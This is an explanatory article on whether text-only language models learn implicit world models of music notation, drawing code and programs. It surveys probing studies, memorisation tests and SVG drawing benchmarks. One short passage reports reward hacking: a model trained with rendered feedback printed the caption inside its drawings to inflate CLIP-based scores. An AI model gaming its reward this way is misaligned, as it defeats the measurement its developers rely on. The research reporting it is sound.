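# Do text-only language models build implicit world models of music, code and images?

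## The question, its terms, and how tunes, pictures and programs become text

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text. Many of them learn only from text, including prose, source code and other typed notation. These text-only models can still write a melody, a program that draws a recognisable animal, or working software. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned something of how music, pictures and computation work, or only what text about them usually looks like.

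The disagreement is usually about what *world model* means. A world model is an internal structure that represents the states of a domain and how they change, and that the language model uses to make predictions. Quanta Magazine compares it to a snow globe carried inside the system. It is *implicit* if the model acquired it as a by-product of predicting text, not as a training target. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which natural language processing researchers split almost evenly on the more general question of whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

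Music, drawing and programming suit this question because all three are *symbolic domains*, meaning that people can write their objects down as discrete symbols. They also have exact rules that determine whether a bar of music is full or two circles touch, and anyone can run a program to see what it prints.

### Predicting the next token

Training starts with a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network receives the tokens up to some point and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. The training procedure then looks up the token that really came next and charges a penalty, which is larger the less probability the network gave to that token. Finally it nudges the network's internal weights so as to make the penalty a little smaller. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the total penalty is

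$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss for a token is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way.

The sceptical view stems from the fact that notes, shapes and variables appear nowhere in the formula. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe it as the view that the network keeps something like a gigantic tally of word sequences (how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a") and has no grasp of whatever produced the pattern. They reject this as a full account. The penalty fixes what the network should output but leaves open how the network computes it. Their first piece of evidence is "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples and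 then abruptly starts getting new examples right, usually while its internal complexity falls, which a mere tally would not do. Grokking shows that prediction can produce compact rules, but not that it has done so for music or drawing, which depends partly on what the training text contains.

### Tunes, pictures and programs as strings

Music reaches the training text mostly through notations that people can type. One is ABC, which writes pitches as letters and which *ChatMusician*, a project that trained a language model further on ABC tunes, describes as text-compatible. Here is one bar of three rising notes:

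```
M:3/4
L:1/8
K:C
G2 A2 B2 |
```

The line `M:3/4` sets the metre at three quarter notes to the bar. `L:1/8` makes an eighth note the unit of length, `K:C` sets the key, and each `2` doubles the unit, so every note is a quarter note. A reader can copy all of this directly from the text, but has to work out that the bar is full by adding three notes of two eighths each to get the six eighths that a 3/4 bar holds.

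That sum is useful to a text predictor, which has to predict whether a bar line comes next. In this tune, though, a simpler rule would work just as well: put a bar line after every third note. The bars `G3 A B2 |` and `G A B c d e |` are also full, but the first has three uneven notes and the second has six even ones. A test therefore needs a collection of tunes with mixed rhythms, where the three-note rule fails and adding up note lengths still works.

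MIDI is the format that electronic instruments and music software share. A MIDI file is binary, so somebody has to write its contents out as text before a language model can do anything with them. Shin and Kaneko (2025), in *Large Language Models' Internal Perception of Symbolic Music*, a study from Keio University, used tuples of pitch, duration, velocity and start time, with 480 clock ticks to a quarter note. Velocity is how hard the player strikes the key, and so roughly loudness. In that format the same bar reads:

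```
(67, 480, 80, 0)
(69, 480, 80, 480)
(71, 480, 80, 960)
```

The pitch numbers count semitones, with middle C at 60, so the distance between two notes is a simple subtraction. In ABC, one has to know that G to A is two semitones and B to C only one. But the tuples don't include bar lines or the metre. To tell whether the bar is full, a reader must get the metre from elsewhere and check that the notes add up to 1,440 ticks. So a model might do well in one notation and badly in the other even though its knowledge of music is the same.

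A language model can write notation that looks right but contains the wrong music. *Adventures in generating music via ChatGPT text prompts* describes asking ChatGPT for "Happy Birthday" in ABC notation. The reply had the right header lines in the right order, including the title, but the notes begin C C G G, A A G, which is the opening of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The header sets four quarter notes to the bar, but the second bar has three and some later bars have five. Yet ChatGPT had just written more or less the correct first two bars of "Happy Birthday" in MusicXML, a much bulkier format. This is a single anecdote about an early system, but it clearly illustrates what the sceptics have in mind.

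Pictures become text as drawing code. SVG, the web's standard language for drawings made of shapes, can produce a simple face in four lines:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="yellow"/>
<circle cx="42" cy="40" r="8" fill="white"/>
<circle cx="58" cy="40" r="8" fill="white"/>
<path d="M 35 65 Q 50 75 65 65" stroke="black" fill="none"/>
```

Each circle has a centre (`cx`, `cy`), a radius and a colour. The last line is a curve that runs from one point to another and bends towards a third. *Rendering* means turning such code into the picture it specifies, and a person who renders this code sees a face at once. The code contains no word for "face", "eye" or "mouth", and it doesn't record that the eyes touch. They meet at exactly one point because their centres are 16 units apart and their radii add up to 16. By convention, SVG measures vertical positions downwards from the top, so a mouth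 curve that bends towards a larger number sags in the middle and looks like a smile. SVG also paints later shapes over earlier ones, so the yellow circle would hide everything else if it came last. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), the MIT study that set the pattern for this kind of test, used code because the models of the time could do little with raw pixel values.

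Programs need no conversion, since they are text to begin with. The difficulty is that what a program does is not on the page:

```
a = [5, 7]
b = a
b.append(9)
```

After the third line runs, the list `a` holds 5, 7 and 9, even though `a` doesn't appear in that line, because in Python the second line gives the same list another name rather than copying it. A program's *program state* is the values of everything it acts on at a given moment, and a language's *formal semantics* are the rules for what each instruction does to that state. The text gives the instructions, and a reader has to apply the rules to work out the states.

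### What "has a world model" can mean

Saying that a language model has a world model of music can mean that it encodes facts about music, that it tracks the state of a piece from note to note, or that it uses this tracked state to predict what follows. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own kind of evidence, and some are harder to establish than others.

Knowing facts is the easiest to test. The experimenter asks how many eighths fill a bar of 3/4, or in which direction SVG coordinates increase, and compares the answers with *chance level*, the score expected from guessing. Right answers support the claim but show little about how the model reached them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a programmer could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table of move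 sequences, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it tracks states. At each position in a text, the network computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, which it uses to make its prediction. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. For the bar of music, an experimenter would run the model over many ABC tunes, record the hidden state at every note, and label each hidden state with the number of eighths so far in the bar. The experimenter would then fit the probe on some of the tunes and test it on the rest.

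Li and colleagues give this idea a precise form. Let $W$ be the world (the tune and its rhythm), let $\alpha$ be the process that turns the world into text, and let $f_1$ be the part of the network that turns text into hidden states. The hidden states contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi$, such that

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every state $w$ of the world, at least to a good approximation. Here $\varphi$ is the count of eighths that a musician would make and $g$ is the probe. The equation demands that reading the count from the network give the same result as reading it from the tune. Everything hangs on the word "simple". Without it, a powerful enough probe could take in the raw notes and do the adding itself, and its success would then be a fact about the probe.

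Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the same property directly from the input. If every note in the collection were a quarter note, counting eighths would amount to counting notes, so finding the count inside the network would show very little. They raise the same concern about real language models. Researchers have found linear maps of world geography in hidden states, but word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear map, so more work would be needed to show that the network learned one. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could read the property from the output. Just before a bar line, a probe for "the bar is full" might only be detecting the network's prediction of the bar line, so a count taken in the middle of the bar is a better target.

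A probe's score has to be judged against a control. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang that trains a second probe on labels it could only memorise and measures how far the real probe beats it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses this kind of check. Its probes predict success or failure from hidden states in *written reasoning*, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. A probe could score well there by detecting a hidden state's position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate at that position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states from the same position, and the real probe is judged by how far it outscores its control. A probe for beats in a bar would need a similar control, because bar lines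 tend to fall at regular intervals along a line of text.

Even a clean probe result doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that probes detect correlations, and that a probe can be trained successfully on numbers that have no causal connection to the output. Experimenters can test whether the model uses the information with an *intervention*. They overwrite part of the hidden state so that the probe reads four eighths instead of six, and then look at the prediction. If the model relies on the count, a bar line should become less likely and another quarter note more likely. If the prediction stays the same, the model probably doesn't use the count.

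Li and colleagues take their main example from a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held this unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. So the network used the unit, though only for one aspect of the output, since sentiment alone doesn't determine the next letter. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did something similar with drawings. They gave one of Anthropic's Claude models the code for a smiling face, without labels, and had it write another in the same style. When they turned down an internal feature they had first identified in ordinary sentences about smiling, the new face frowned. They also found a feature for eyes that became active on a small circle only if a larger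 circle for the head had come before it. Tracking a drawing requires this sort of sensitivity to its state. They offer these findings as preliminary. Claude models also take images as input, so the result cannot show what text alone would have taught them.

Li and colleagues use a deliberately modest definition, which a network can satisfy by representing the current state of things, even if it cannot work out what an action would change. Mitchell reports a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that goes further. It runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of how the planets move) to a full simulator that can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell saw little evidence of simulators inside language models. A probe for the current beat could not establish that a model represents how states change. This is one reason programs matter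 so much here, since predicting what a program will do means working through its changes of state.

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, "world model" has its own definition, which causes some confusion. It means a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a distribution over starting states. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the change is adding that token to the text. This is formally correct, but it doesn't settle whether language models build world models of music, code or images, because the states it describes are strings of text rather than beats, variables or shapes.

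### Recall as a rival explanation

The web contains both notation and a great deal of prose about it. ABC tunes appear alongside titles, lessons on metre and forum posts about wrong notes, and programmers publish code with comments and sample output. Sharma and colleagues therefore use "text" to mean every string on the internet, including code. They warn that comments and variable names in published drawing code often reveal what the picture shows, so they collected new drawings from volunteers. Test material can also end up in training data. While preparing its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that the training data included parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, and it left those results out.

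A correct answer may therefore be a memory of the same item, or of something very like it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, devised a way to separate recall from a skill that carries over. They took tasks that models did well on and changed one rule, keeping the reasoning the same. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, and a model that leans on familiar cases should do worse. To make sure the model had understood the new rule, they also set a much easier question about it. These are the scores of GPT-4, in per cent, when it wrote out its reasoning first:

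| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score | Changed score | Easy question on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a program's output | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Draw an object with code | Upright | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Name the *n*th note of a famous tune | C major | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Place the fingers for a guitar chord | Standard tuning | Lowest string tuned down to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100.0 |

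GPT-4 nearly always interpreted the new rule correctly but still lost a large part of its score. Its performance also depended on how common the new rule was. It did better with the popular guitar tuning in the table than with rarer tunings. In a related compass task, swapping north and south lowered its score from 98 to 71, while swapping east and west lowered it to 23. Wu and colleagues suggest that the north–south swap may have been familiar from plotting software in which, as in SVG, vertical coordinates increase downwards.

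The drops do not show that the model relied only on recall. Most scores on the changed tasks are well above chance, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in varying proportions. Some of the changed tasks may also be harder. A musician who knows a tune in C major and has to name one of its notes in another key will often find the note in C first and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the extra step is itself a sign of attachment to the familiar key. That seems fair, but the added difficulty still makes the size of the drop an imprecise measure of memorisation. The figures come from a March 2023 model, and far stronger ones have appeared since, but the same test design of new material, changed rules and code without telltale names can be used on them.

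### Which models have seen only text

Most flagship models since 2024 have had images or sound in their training data, so they are poor evidence of what text alone can teach. GPT-4 is an awkward case because the MIT study of drawing and the Keio study of music both relied on it and treated it as a text model. OpenAI's technical report calls it multimodal, meaning that it accepts images as well as text. Sharma and colleagues note that they used plain GPT-4 and not the version with vision, but that choice limits only what a user can put in. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) states that both versions had the same training process, which began with predicting the next word over a large dataset of "text and image data". The technical report lists separate "no vision" exam scores, but these don't show that the model was trained without images.

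Some models are more clearly text-only. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, identifies GPT-4 as the first to accept images, which puts GPT-3.5 among the text-only models, although OpenAI has published little about its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4, and the text-only models in China's Qwen and DeepSeek families are stronger and more recent. However, Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic text, some of it generated by GPT-4, so some of what Phi-4 learned about how things look may have come from a model trained on images. The safest case is a network that researchers train themselves on text they control, as in the study of programs for Karel, a toy robot. Even in a text-only model, knowledge is not necessarily implicit. The *ChatMusician* team used only text, but deliberately trained its model on music.

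GPT-4's results are still usable, though its successes at drawing may owe something to images and so cannot by themselves establish what a model can learn from text. Its failures are, if anything, more telling, since the model fell short even with any help from images. Where a study also tested GPT-3.5, as Sharma and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did, the GPT-3.5 score is the better evidence about text alone.

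## Drawing pictures by writing code

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft showed that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn by writing a program in TikZ, a language for adding figures to typeset documents. The picture became a popular example of a language model doing something visual. It was weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone, because GPT-4's training data included images. A single drawing also can't show how often a model succeeds or whether similar code was in its training data. Sharma and colleagues started from Bubeck's examples and set out to measure the ability in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

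### Shapes, objects and scenes

The MIT researchers prepared descriptions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest were 1,500 descriptions of points, lines and two- or three-dimensional shapes with a given colour, texture, location or arrangement. The middle level was the 1,000 most frequent objects in ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs. The hardest were 1,000 captions from the photograph collection MS-COCO, such as one of a chef standing next to a counter with jars. For each description, the researchers asked a model for code, ran it and kept the picture. They excluded GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2 at this stage because those models could not reliably write drawing code that ran.

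Every model had to draw in four languages. Matplotlib is a Python library for charts, Processing is a Java-based language popular with artists, and TikZ is the language used to draw the unicorn. The fourth, turtle, typically moves a pen by relative steps, so each line's position depends on all the earlier moves. A model that can draw a bicycle in only one of these languages may be doing little more than recalling code. Sharma and colleagues reason that if it can draw one in all four, it may represent bicycles in a way that doesn't depend on the language.

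They scored the drawings with CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures that rates how well a picture and a text match. CLIP compared each drawing with every description at the same level, and the score was the percentage of descriptions that ranked below the right one. If "frog" ranks 50th out of 1,000 objects for a drawing of a frog, the drawing scores about 95. A drawing unrelated to its description would score 50 on average.

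By this measure, the models did worse as they moved from shapes to scenes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drew complicated scenes more accurately in Processing and TikZ than in matplotlib and turtle. Still, the models managed some combinations that few published programs are likely to contain, including a car-shaped birthday cake. They could also draw the same thing in several quite different ways, which counts against their having only one stored template for each word.

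The models' drawings lacked texture and precise outlines, and objects that should touch often didn't. The models had particular trouble when a description called for several shapes in a specific arrangement, although they could draw a row of bicycles. A row may be easy because a loop in the code can repeat one bicycle at regular intervals. All the models drew digits badly in all four languages, possibly because text uses digits constantly but hardly ever describes what they look like.

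CLIP is poor at judging how a drawing is arranged. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) took 200 drawings whose captions mentioned a colour, a quantity and a spatial relation, and changed each caption to make one of these wrong. CLIP's score hardly moved when the count was wrong or the spatial relation was reversed. It fell sharply only when they replaced the whole drawing with something crude, such as a few coloured circles. Sharma and colleagues found that their ranks agreed well with human judgments (a correlation of 0.82), but their ranking mostly relies on CLIP to tell one subject from another. A high rank is therefore decent evidence that a drawing looks like a frog, but poor evidence that the legs are in the right places.

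### Recognising what people drew

A model that understands drawing code should be able to read it as well as write it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with drawings they had collected from volunteers, so that comments and variable names in the code wouldn't give away the subject. Each volunteer had two minutes to draw an object or scene, and the drawing tool recorded every step as Processing code. CLIP filtered out drawings that didn't resemble their subject, which left 162 objects and 113 scenes. The models received the code and five possible answers, so guessing would score 0.2.

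| Model | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci (an older GPT-3.5 model) | 0.136 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.228 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4 | 0.234 | 0.212 |
| Chance level | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The only one of these scores clearly above chance is GPT-3.5's on scenes. It identified 43 of 113, and guessing would have found about 23. On the 162 drawings of objects, GPT-4 got 38 right and GPT-3.5 got 37, against about 32 from guessing, a difference that could easily be luck. It is also strange that GPT-3.5 beat chance on scenes and GPT-4 did not, since GPT-4 draws better.

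The models often failed to recognise drawings of things they could draw well themselves, which people can normally do. The drawings they missed tended to be unusual depictions. One explanation is that a model can draw a cat by assembling typical cat parts, but to recognise someone else's drawing of one, it has to work out from a list of coordinates what the strokes form together. Later recognition tests used stronger models and more varied questions, but this early result is a good reason not to treat a nice drawing as proof that the model has worked out what its own code looks like.

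### Improving a drawing without seeing it

A model may have the relevant knowledge and still produce a bad first drawing, because the prompt failed to bring it out. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving a model its own code, telling it that the code did not accurately represent the subject, and asking how it could do better. They repeated this up to 20 times per drawing. The feedback was always the same and the model never received the picture, so it got no visual information from outside.

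The drawings improved anyway, usually by gaining a few features at a time. After 20 rounds of revision, GPT-3.5 came close to GPT-4's average. Twenty attempts give a model more chances to get lucky, so the researchers also had it draw each subject 20 times from scratch and kept the best result. Revision still did better. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have had more knowledge than its first drawings showed. It is less clear what that knowledge consists of, because the improvement was again measured with CLIP, and adding whiskers and a tail makes a drawing more recognisable as a cat even if they are slightly in the wrong place.

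### Training a vision network on the drawings

The last experiment asked whether the drawings resemble the visible world closely enough to teach another system to see. It ran as follows:

1. Sharma and colleagues pooled about 80,000 pictures that the language models had drawn.
2. They blended these in random proportions, six at a time, to get 1.3 million training images.
3. They trained a standard vision network, a ResNet-50, on the blends without any labels. In this kind of training, called contrastive learning, the network has to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.
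4. They froze the network and trained a single linear layer on top of it to sort the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 categories. This layer did use labels, but it could only work with the features that the frozen network already computed.

Step 4 makes the score a test of the features. They repeated the procedure with other image collections of the same size.

| Images used to train the network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Gain over no training |
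|---|---|---|
| None | 4.36 | – |
| Dead leaves (random overlapping shapes) | 20.00 | 15.64 |
| Fractals | 23.86 | 19.50 |
| Language models' drawings, without GPT-4's | 33.60 | 29.24 |
| Language models' drawings, with GPT-4's | 36.16 | 31.80 |
| StyleGAN (varied images from one generator) | 38.12 | 33.76 |
| Shaders-21k (thousands of small image programs) | 44.83 | 40.47 |
| Drawings with GPT-4's, mixed with Shaders-21k | 46.03 | 41.67 |
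| Real photographs of places | 55.59 | 51.23 |

Much of the jump from 4.36 to 36.16 has nothing to do with knowledge of objects. Dead-leaves images depict nothing, yet they produce 15.64 of the 31.80 points, or about half. Fractals produce about 60%. A vision network can apparently learn a good deal from any picture with edges, overlaps and shapes of different sizes.

That leaves between 12 and 16 points that the simple images don't account for. Variety may explain more of this gap than the language models' knowledge of how things look. The drawings come from a great many different programs, while dead leaves come from one. The StyleGAN images and the shaders do better still, though their generators weren't asked to depict particular objects. Sharma and colleagues think the drawings do worse than the shaders because they lack texture, and mixing the two collections gives the best result of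 any artificial images. However, the mixture scores only 1.2 points higher than the shaders alone. A sharper control would have kept the shapes and colours of every drawing and scattered their positions at random. If accuracy had then dropped, the arrangement of the parts would have accounted for some of the gain.

The figure of 33.60, which uses only drawings from GPT-3.5 models, is better evidence of what can be learned from text than 36.16, which includes drawings by GPT-4 that may reflect what it learned from images. Measured against 33.60, dead leaves achieve 53% of the gain and fractals two thirds. The 2.56-point difference between the two collections doesn't measure the effect of GPT-4's training on images, because GPT-4 was also a stronger model in general and removing its drawings made the collection smaller.

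### What newer models can draw

Drawing has since become a routine test of new models. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, asked 16 models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle because such a file was unlikely to be online already. His test caught on, which made the prompt less novel. Tom Gally later wrote 30 similar prompts with Claude's help and ran them on nine leading models. Willison (2025), in *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark*, describes the results for a butterfly inspecting a steam engine. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which is multimodal, drew the best engine, with the butterfly hovering near the chimney. The text-only DeepSeek V3.2-Exp drew an engine that was little more than a floating brown capsule with barely any chimney.

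Larger benchmarks don't show such a clear divide. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorted real icons into easy, medium and hard by the number of paths, control points and complex commands in their code, and had models draw them from descriptions. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that writes out its reasoning first, did about as well as the multimodal GPT-4o. On a CLIP-based measure of how well drawings matched their descriptions, R1 scored 91.4 on easy icons and 83.1 on hard ones, while GPT-4o scored 91.0 and 82.8. *SVGenius* concludes that multimodal models draw better than text-only ones, but the numbers it gives for this compare GPT-4o working from a picture and a description with GPT-4o working from a description alone. That comparison shows that having a picture to copy helps, but it is weak evidence of what a model trained without pictures can do.

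The most detailed scores for text-only models come from *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its 3,200 prompts combine common objects, and each tests one thing, such as giving each object the right colour or placing one behind another. A judge model marks each drawing out of 100, which avoids relying on CLIP for counts and positions. The last column is the average over the whole test, including parts not listed here.

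| Model | Training data | Colour | Texture | 2D position | Depth | Total number of objects | Objects recognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Text | 7.1 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 42.6 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Text | 54.3 | 31.4 | 43.6 | 33.5 | 79.9 | 21.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 72.6 | 48.4 | 59.3 | 43.8 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | Text and images | 62.2 | 34.3 | 49.7 | 37.3 | 85.9 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
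| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | Text and images | 90.5 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 94.9 | 78.9 | 84.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-4o on nearly every measure, so images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching its level. Claude is far ahead of both, but its lead can't be attributed to images because the models also differ in size, training and programming skill. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking closely follows how well the models write code in general.

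The pattern within each row is better evidence of what the models have learned. DeepSeek-R1 usually draws the right number of objects, but the judge often can't tell what they are. GPT-4o has the same weakness, so never having seen a picture can't fully explain it. Every model here also struggles with texture, as GPT-3.5 did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SVG, in which red takes one word but the shine on a metal apple takes a series of extra shapes. Depth is also awkward in SVG because the code for a nearer object has to come later in the file. Some apparent ignorance of the visual world may therefore be difficulty with the drawing language.

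Models have kept getting better at drawing by writing code. Cipriano and colleagues collected nearly 13,000 human ratings of how well drawings fit their captions and trained a judge model to reproduce them. In September 2026 they used it to score 16 systems on 1,616 new captions. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 3.99 out of 5, ahead of GPT-5 mini with 3.61 and GPT-4o with 2.49. The best open system built specifically to write SVG scored 1.86. All the leaders are multimodal, so these scores show how well current systems draw but not how much of that ability a model could learn from text alone.

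### Learning from the rendered picture

Ordinary next-token training may penalize a wrong digit in a coordinate only slightly, even if the error puts an eye outside the face. In reinforcement learning from rendered output, a program renders the model's code as a picture, another model scores the picture, and training makes high-scoring drawings more likely.

Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark in the table above, did this with Qwen-2.5-7B, its weakest entry. For each caption the model writes a group of SVG programs. A program that doesn't render gets no reward. For one that does, an image–text network similar to CLIP turns the caption into a list of numbers $\mathbf{t}$ and the picture into a list $\mathbf{v}$, and the reward is

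$$R = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{v}) + 1}{2},$$

which runs from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for a perfect match. The procedure then compares each drawing with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If four drawings score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the best gets an $A_i$ of about 1.4, the worst gets about −1.4 and the other two get 0. The procedure raises the probability of the tokens in the program that made the best drawing and lowers it for those in the program that made the worst. No one has to supply a correct program, and the language model itself never receives an image.

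The model's average on the compositional test rose from 8.8 to 60.8, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's. It also began to divide objects into more parts, building a motorcycle from four parts early in training and from eight, in better positions, later. It started to add plausible but unrequested details, like sprinkles on a cake.

Chen and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a barely trained version of the model would need between a million and 100 million attempts for its best drawing to match the later versions' best. In practice, then, reinforcement learning added something new rather than merely bringing out drawings that the model could already produce occasionally.

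Much of what the training added probably came from pictures. When the researchers used CLIP for the reward, the model tended to use plain reds and blues. With SigLIP, a related network, it tended to use muted, greyish shades. The captions were the same, so the difference in colour must have come from the image network. Chen and colleagues describe the process as implicitly distilling visual knowledge into the language model. A model trained this way still takes only text as input, but it is no longer evidence of what can be learned from text alone.

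The model also needs some drawing ability to begin with. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the text-only Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 captions, using a vision model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each drawing fitted its caption as the reward. Qwen3-8B's score on descriptions of everyday photographs rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. These scores came from a larger model in the same family as the vision model, so the two may share some biases. A smaller Qwen3 model didn't benefit at all, and Rodriguez and colleagues think it knew too little SVG for the feedback to help.

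Qwen3-8B also learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring. SVG can display text, and the model printed the caption inside the picture, which raised its scores from CLIP-based scorers. The researchers had to strip such text before scoring.

Rendered feedback also helps models that have already learned from images. *VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it on the multimodal Qwen3-VL 8B and raised the model's overall score from 58.74 to 66.05 across drawing from text, drawing from sketches, editing and captioning. Because the model had already seen many pictures, at least part of its gain may have come from learning to express a known appearance in code, a skill that a text-only model also needs.

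## Working out what a picture shows from its code

When a model writes a drawing program, the prompt specifies what the picture should show, and the model can pick an easy way to draw it. It has neither advantage when it reads someone else's program, which may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly did little better than chance on the volunteers' drawings in the MIT study. Researchers have since tested stronger models on more varied questions.

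### One path, step by step

This is a complete drawing, without names or comments:

```
<path d="M 90 30 Q 25 90 10 50 Q 25 10 90 70 Z" stroke="black" fill="none"/>
```

To identify it without rendering it, a reader has to make several inferences:

1. `M` puts the pen at a point. `Q` draws a curve that bends towards the first point after it and ends at the second. `Z` draws a straight line back to the start. The outline therefore consists of two curves and a straight line.
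2. The first curve runs from the upper right, (90, 30), to the far left, (10, 50). The second runs from there to the lower right, (90, 70), and is a mirror image of the first.
3. The first curve starts above the middle of the picture but bends towards a point far below it, and the second does the reverse. They must therefore cross. They do so at (66, 50), although the number 66 appears nowhere in the code.
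4. The crossing divides the outline into two loops. The left one is long and rounded. The right one is shorter and widens towards a straight edge.
5. A rounded body that narrows to a point and then flares out is a common way to draw a fish.

A model needs to work out that the curves cross, but not exactly where. If the points (25, 90) and (25, 10) swapped places, the curves would no longer cross and the shape would look something like a bullet instead of a fish. The code for the two shapes would look almost the same, so familiarity with the look of SVG files isn't enough to tell them apart.

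### Questions about SVG and CAD programs

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, built a test of this ability called SGP-Bench. It has 1,085 SVG drawings with four questions each. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the rendered pictures and people checked them, but the models under test received only the code. Some questions ask what the whole drawing shows. Others ask about the colour, shape or number of its parts, or need a further step, such as working out what the object is for. Another 2,400 questions are about computer-aided design (CAD) programs, which specify mechanical parts and sketches. The prompt explained the rules of each CAD language. All questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

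| Model | Training data | Whole drawing | Counting | Colour | Shape | All SVG | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 33.9 | 38.5 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 46.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text | 31.9 | 45.1 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 40.0 | 54.3 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 57.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 37.6 | 58.4 | 81.6 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text and images | 50.5 | 58.4 | 89.1 | 75.8 | 67.4 | 74.2 |

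Colour questions are the easiest, presumably because SVG code states colours outright and the model only has to find the right part. The text-only models do far worse at saying what the whole drawing shows, which is the question most like the fish example, and even those scores may overstate what they got from the code. The very small Gemma 1.1 2B scored exactly 25 on colour, no better than guessing, so it probably understood little of the code, yet it scored 32.1 on whole drawings. The wording of the options may well hint at the right answer. If so, GPT-3.5's 31.9 is no evidence that it understood the drawings, and the larger Llama models' lead from reading the code is nearer 6 to 8 points than 13 to 15.

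Claude has a large lead on questions about whole drawings. GPT-4o's lead may be exaggerated, because Qiu and colleagues list its score on these questions as 78.7, while its overall SVG average of 63.3 and its other scores imply about 52. On CAD questions, the largest Llama comes within three points of Claude.

SVG files are common online, so Qiu and colleagues checked whether the models were recalling them. They made five shifted copies of each drawing and five shifted and rotated copies, then asked the same questions. Moving the fish 5 units right and 3 down, for example, changes the start of its code from `M 90 30 Q 25 90` to `M 95 33 Q 30 93`. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58.0 on the originals, 57.0 on the shifted copies and 54.8 on the copies that were also rotated. GPT-3.5's score hardly changed.

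These results are strong evidence against recall of exact files. They don't rule out a looser kind of recall, because the colours, the types of command and the order of the shapes stayed the same, and the movements were small. Qiu and colleagues also report that most models gave the same answer to at least 80 per cent of a drawing's copies. This consistency is limited evidence of understanding, since Gemma 1.1 2B, a small model, was among the most consistent.

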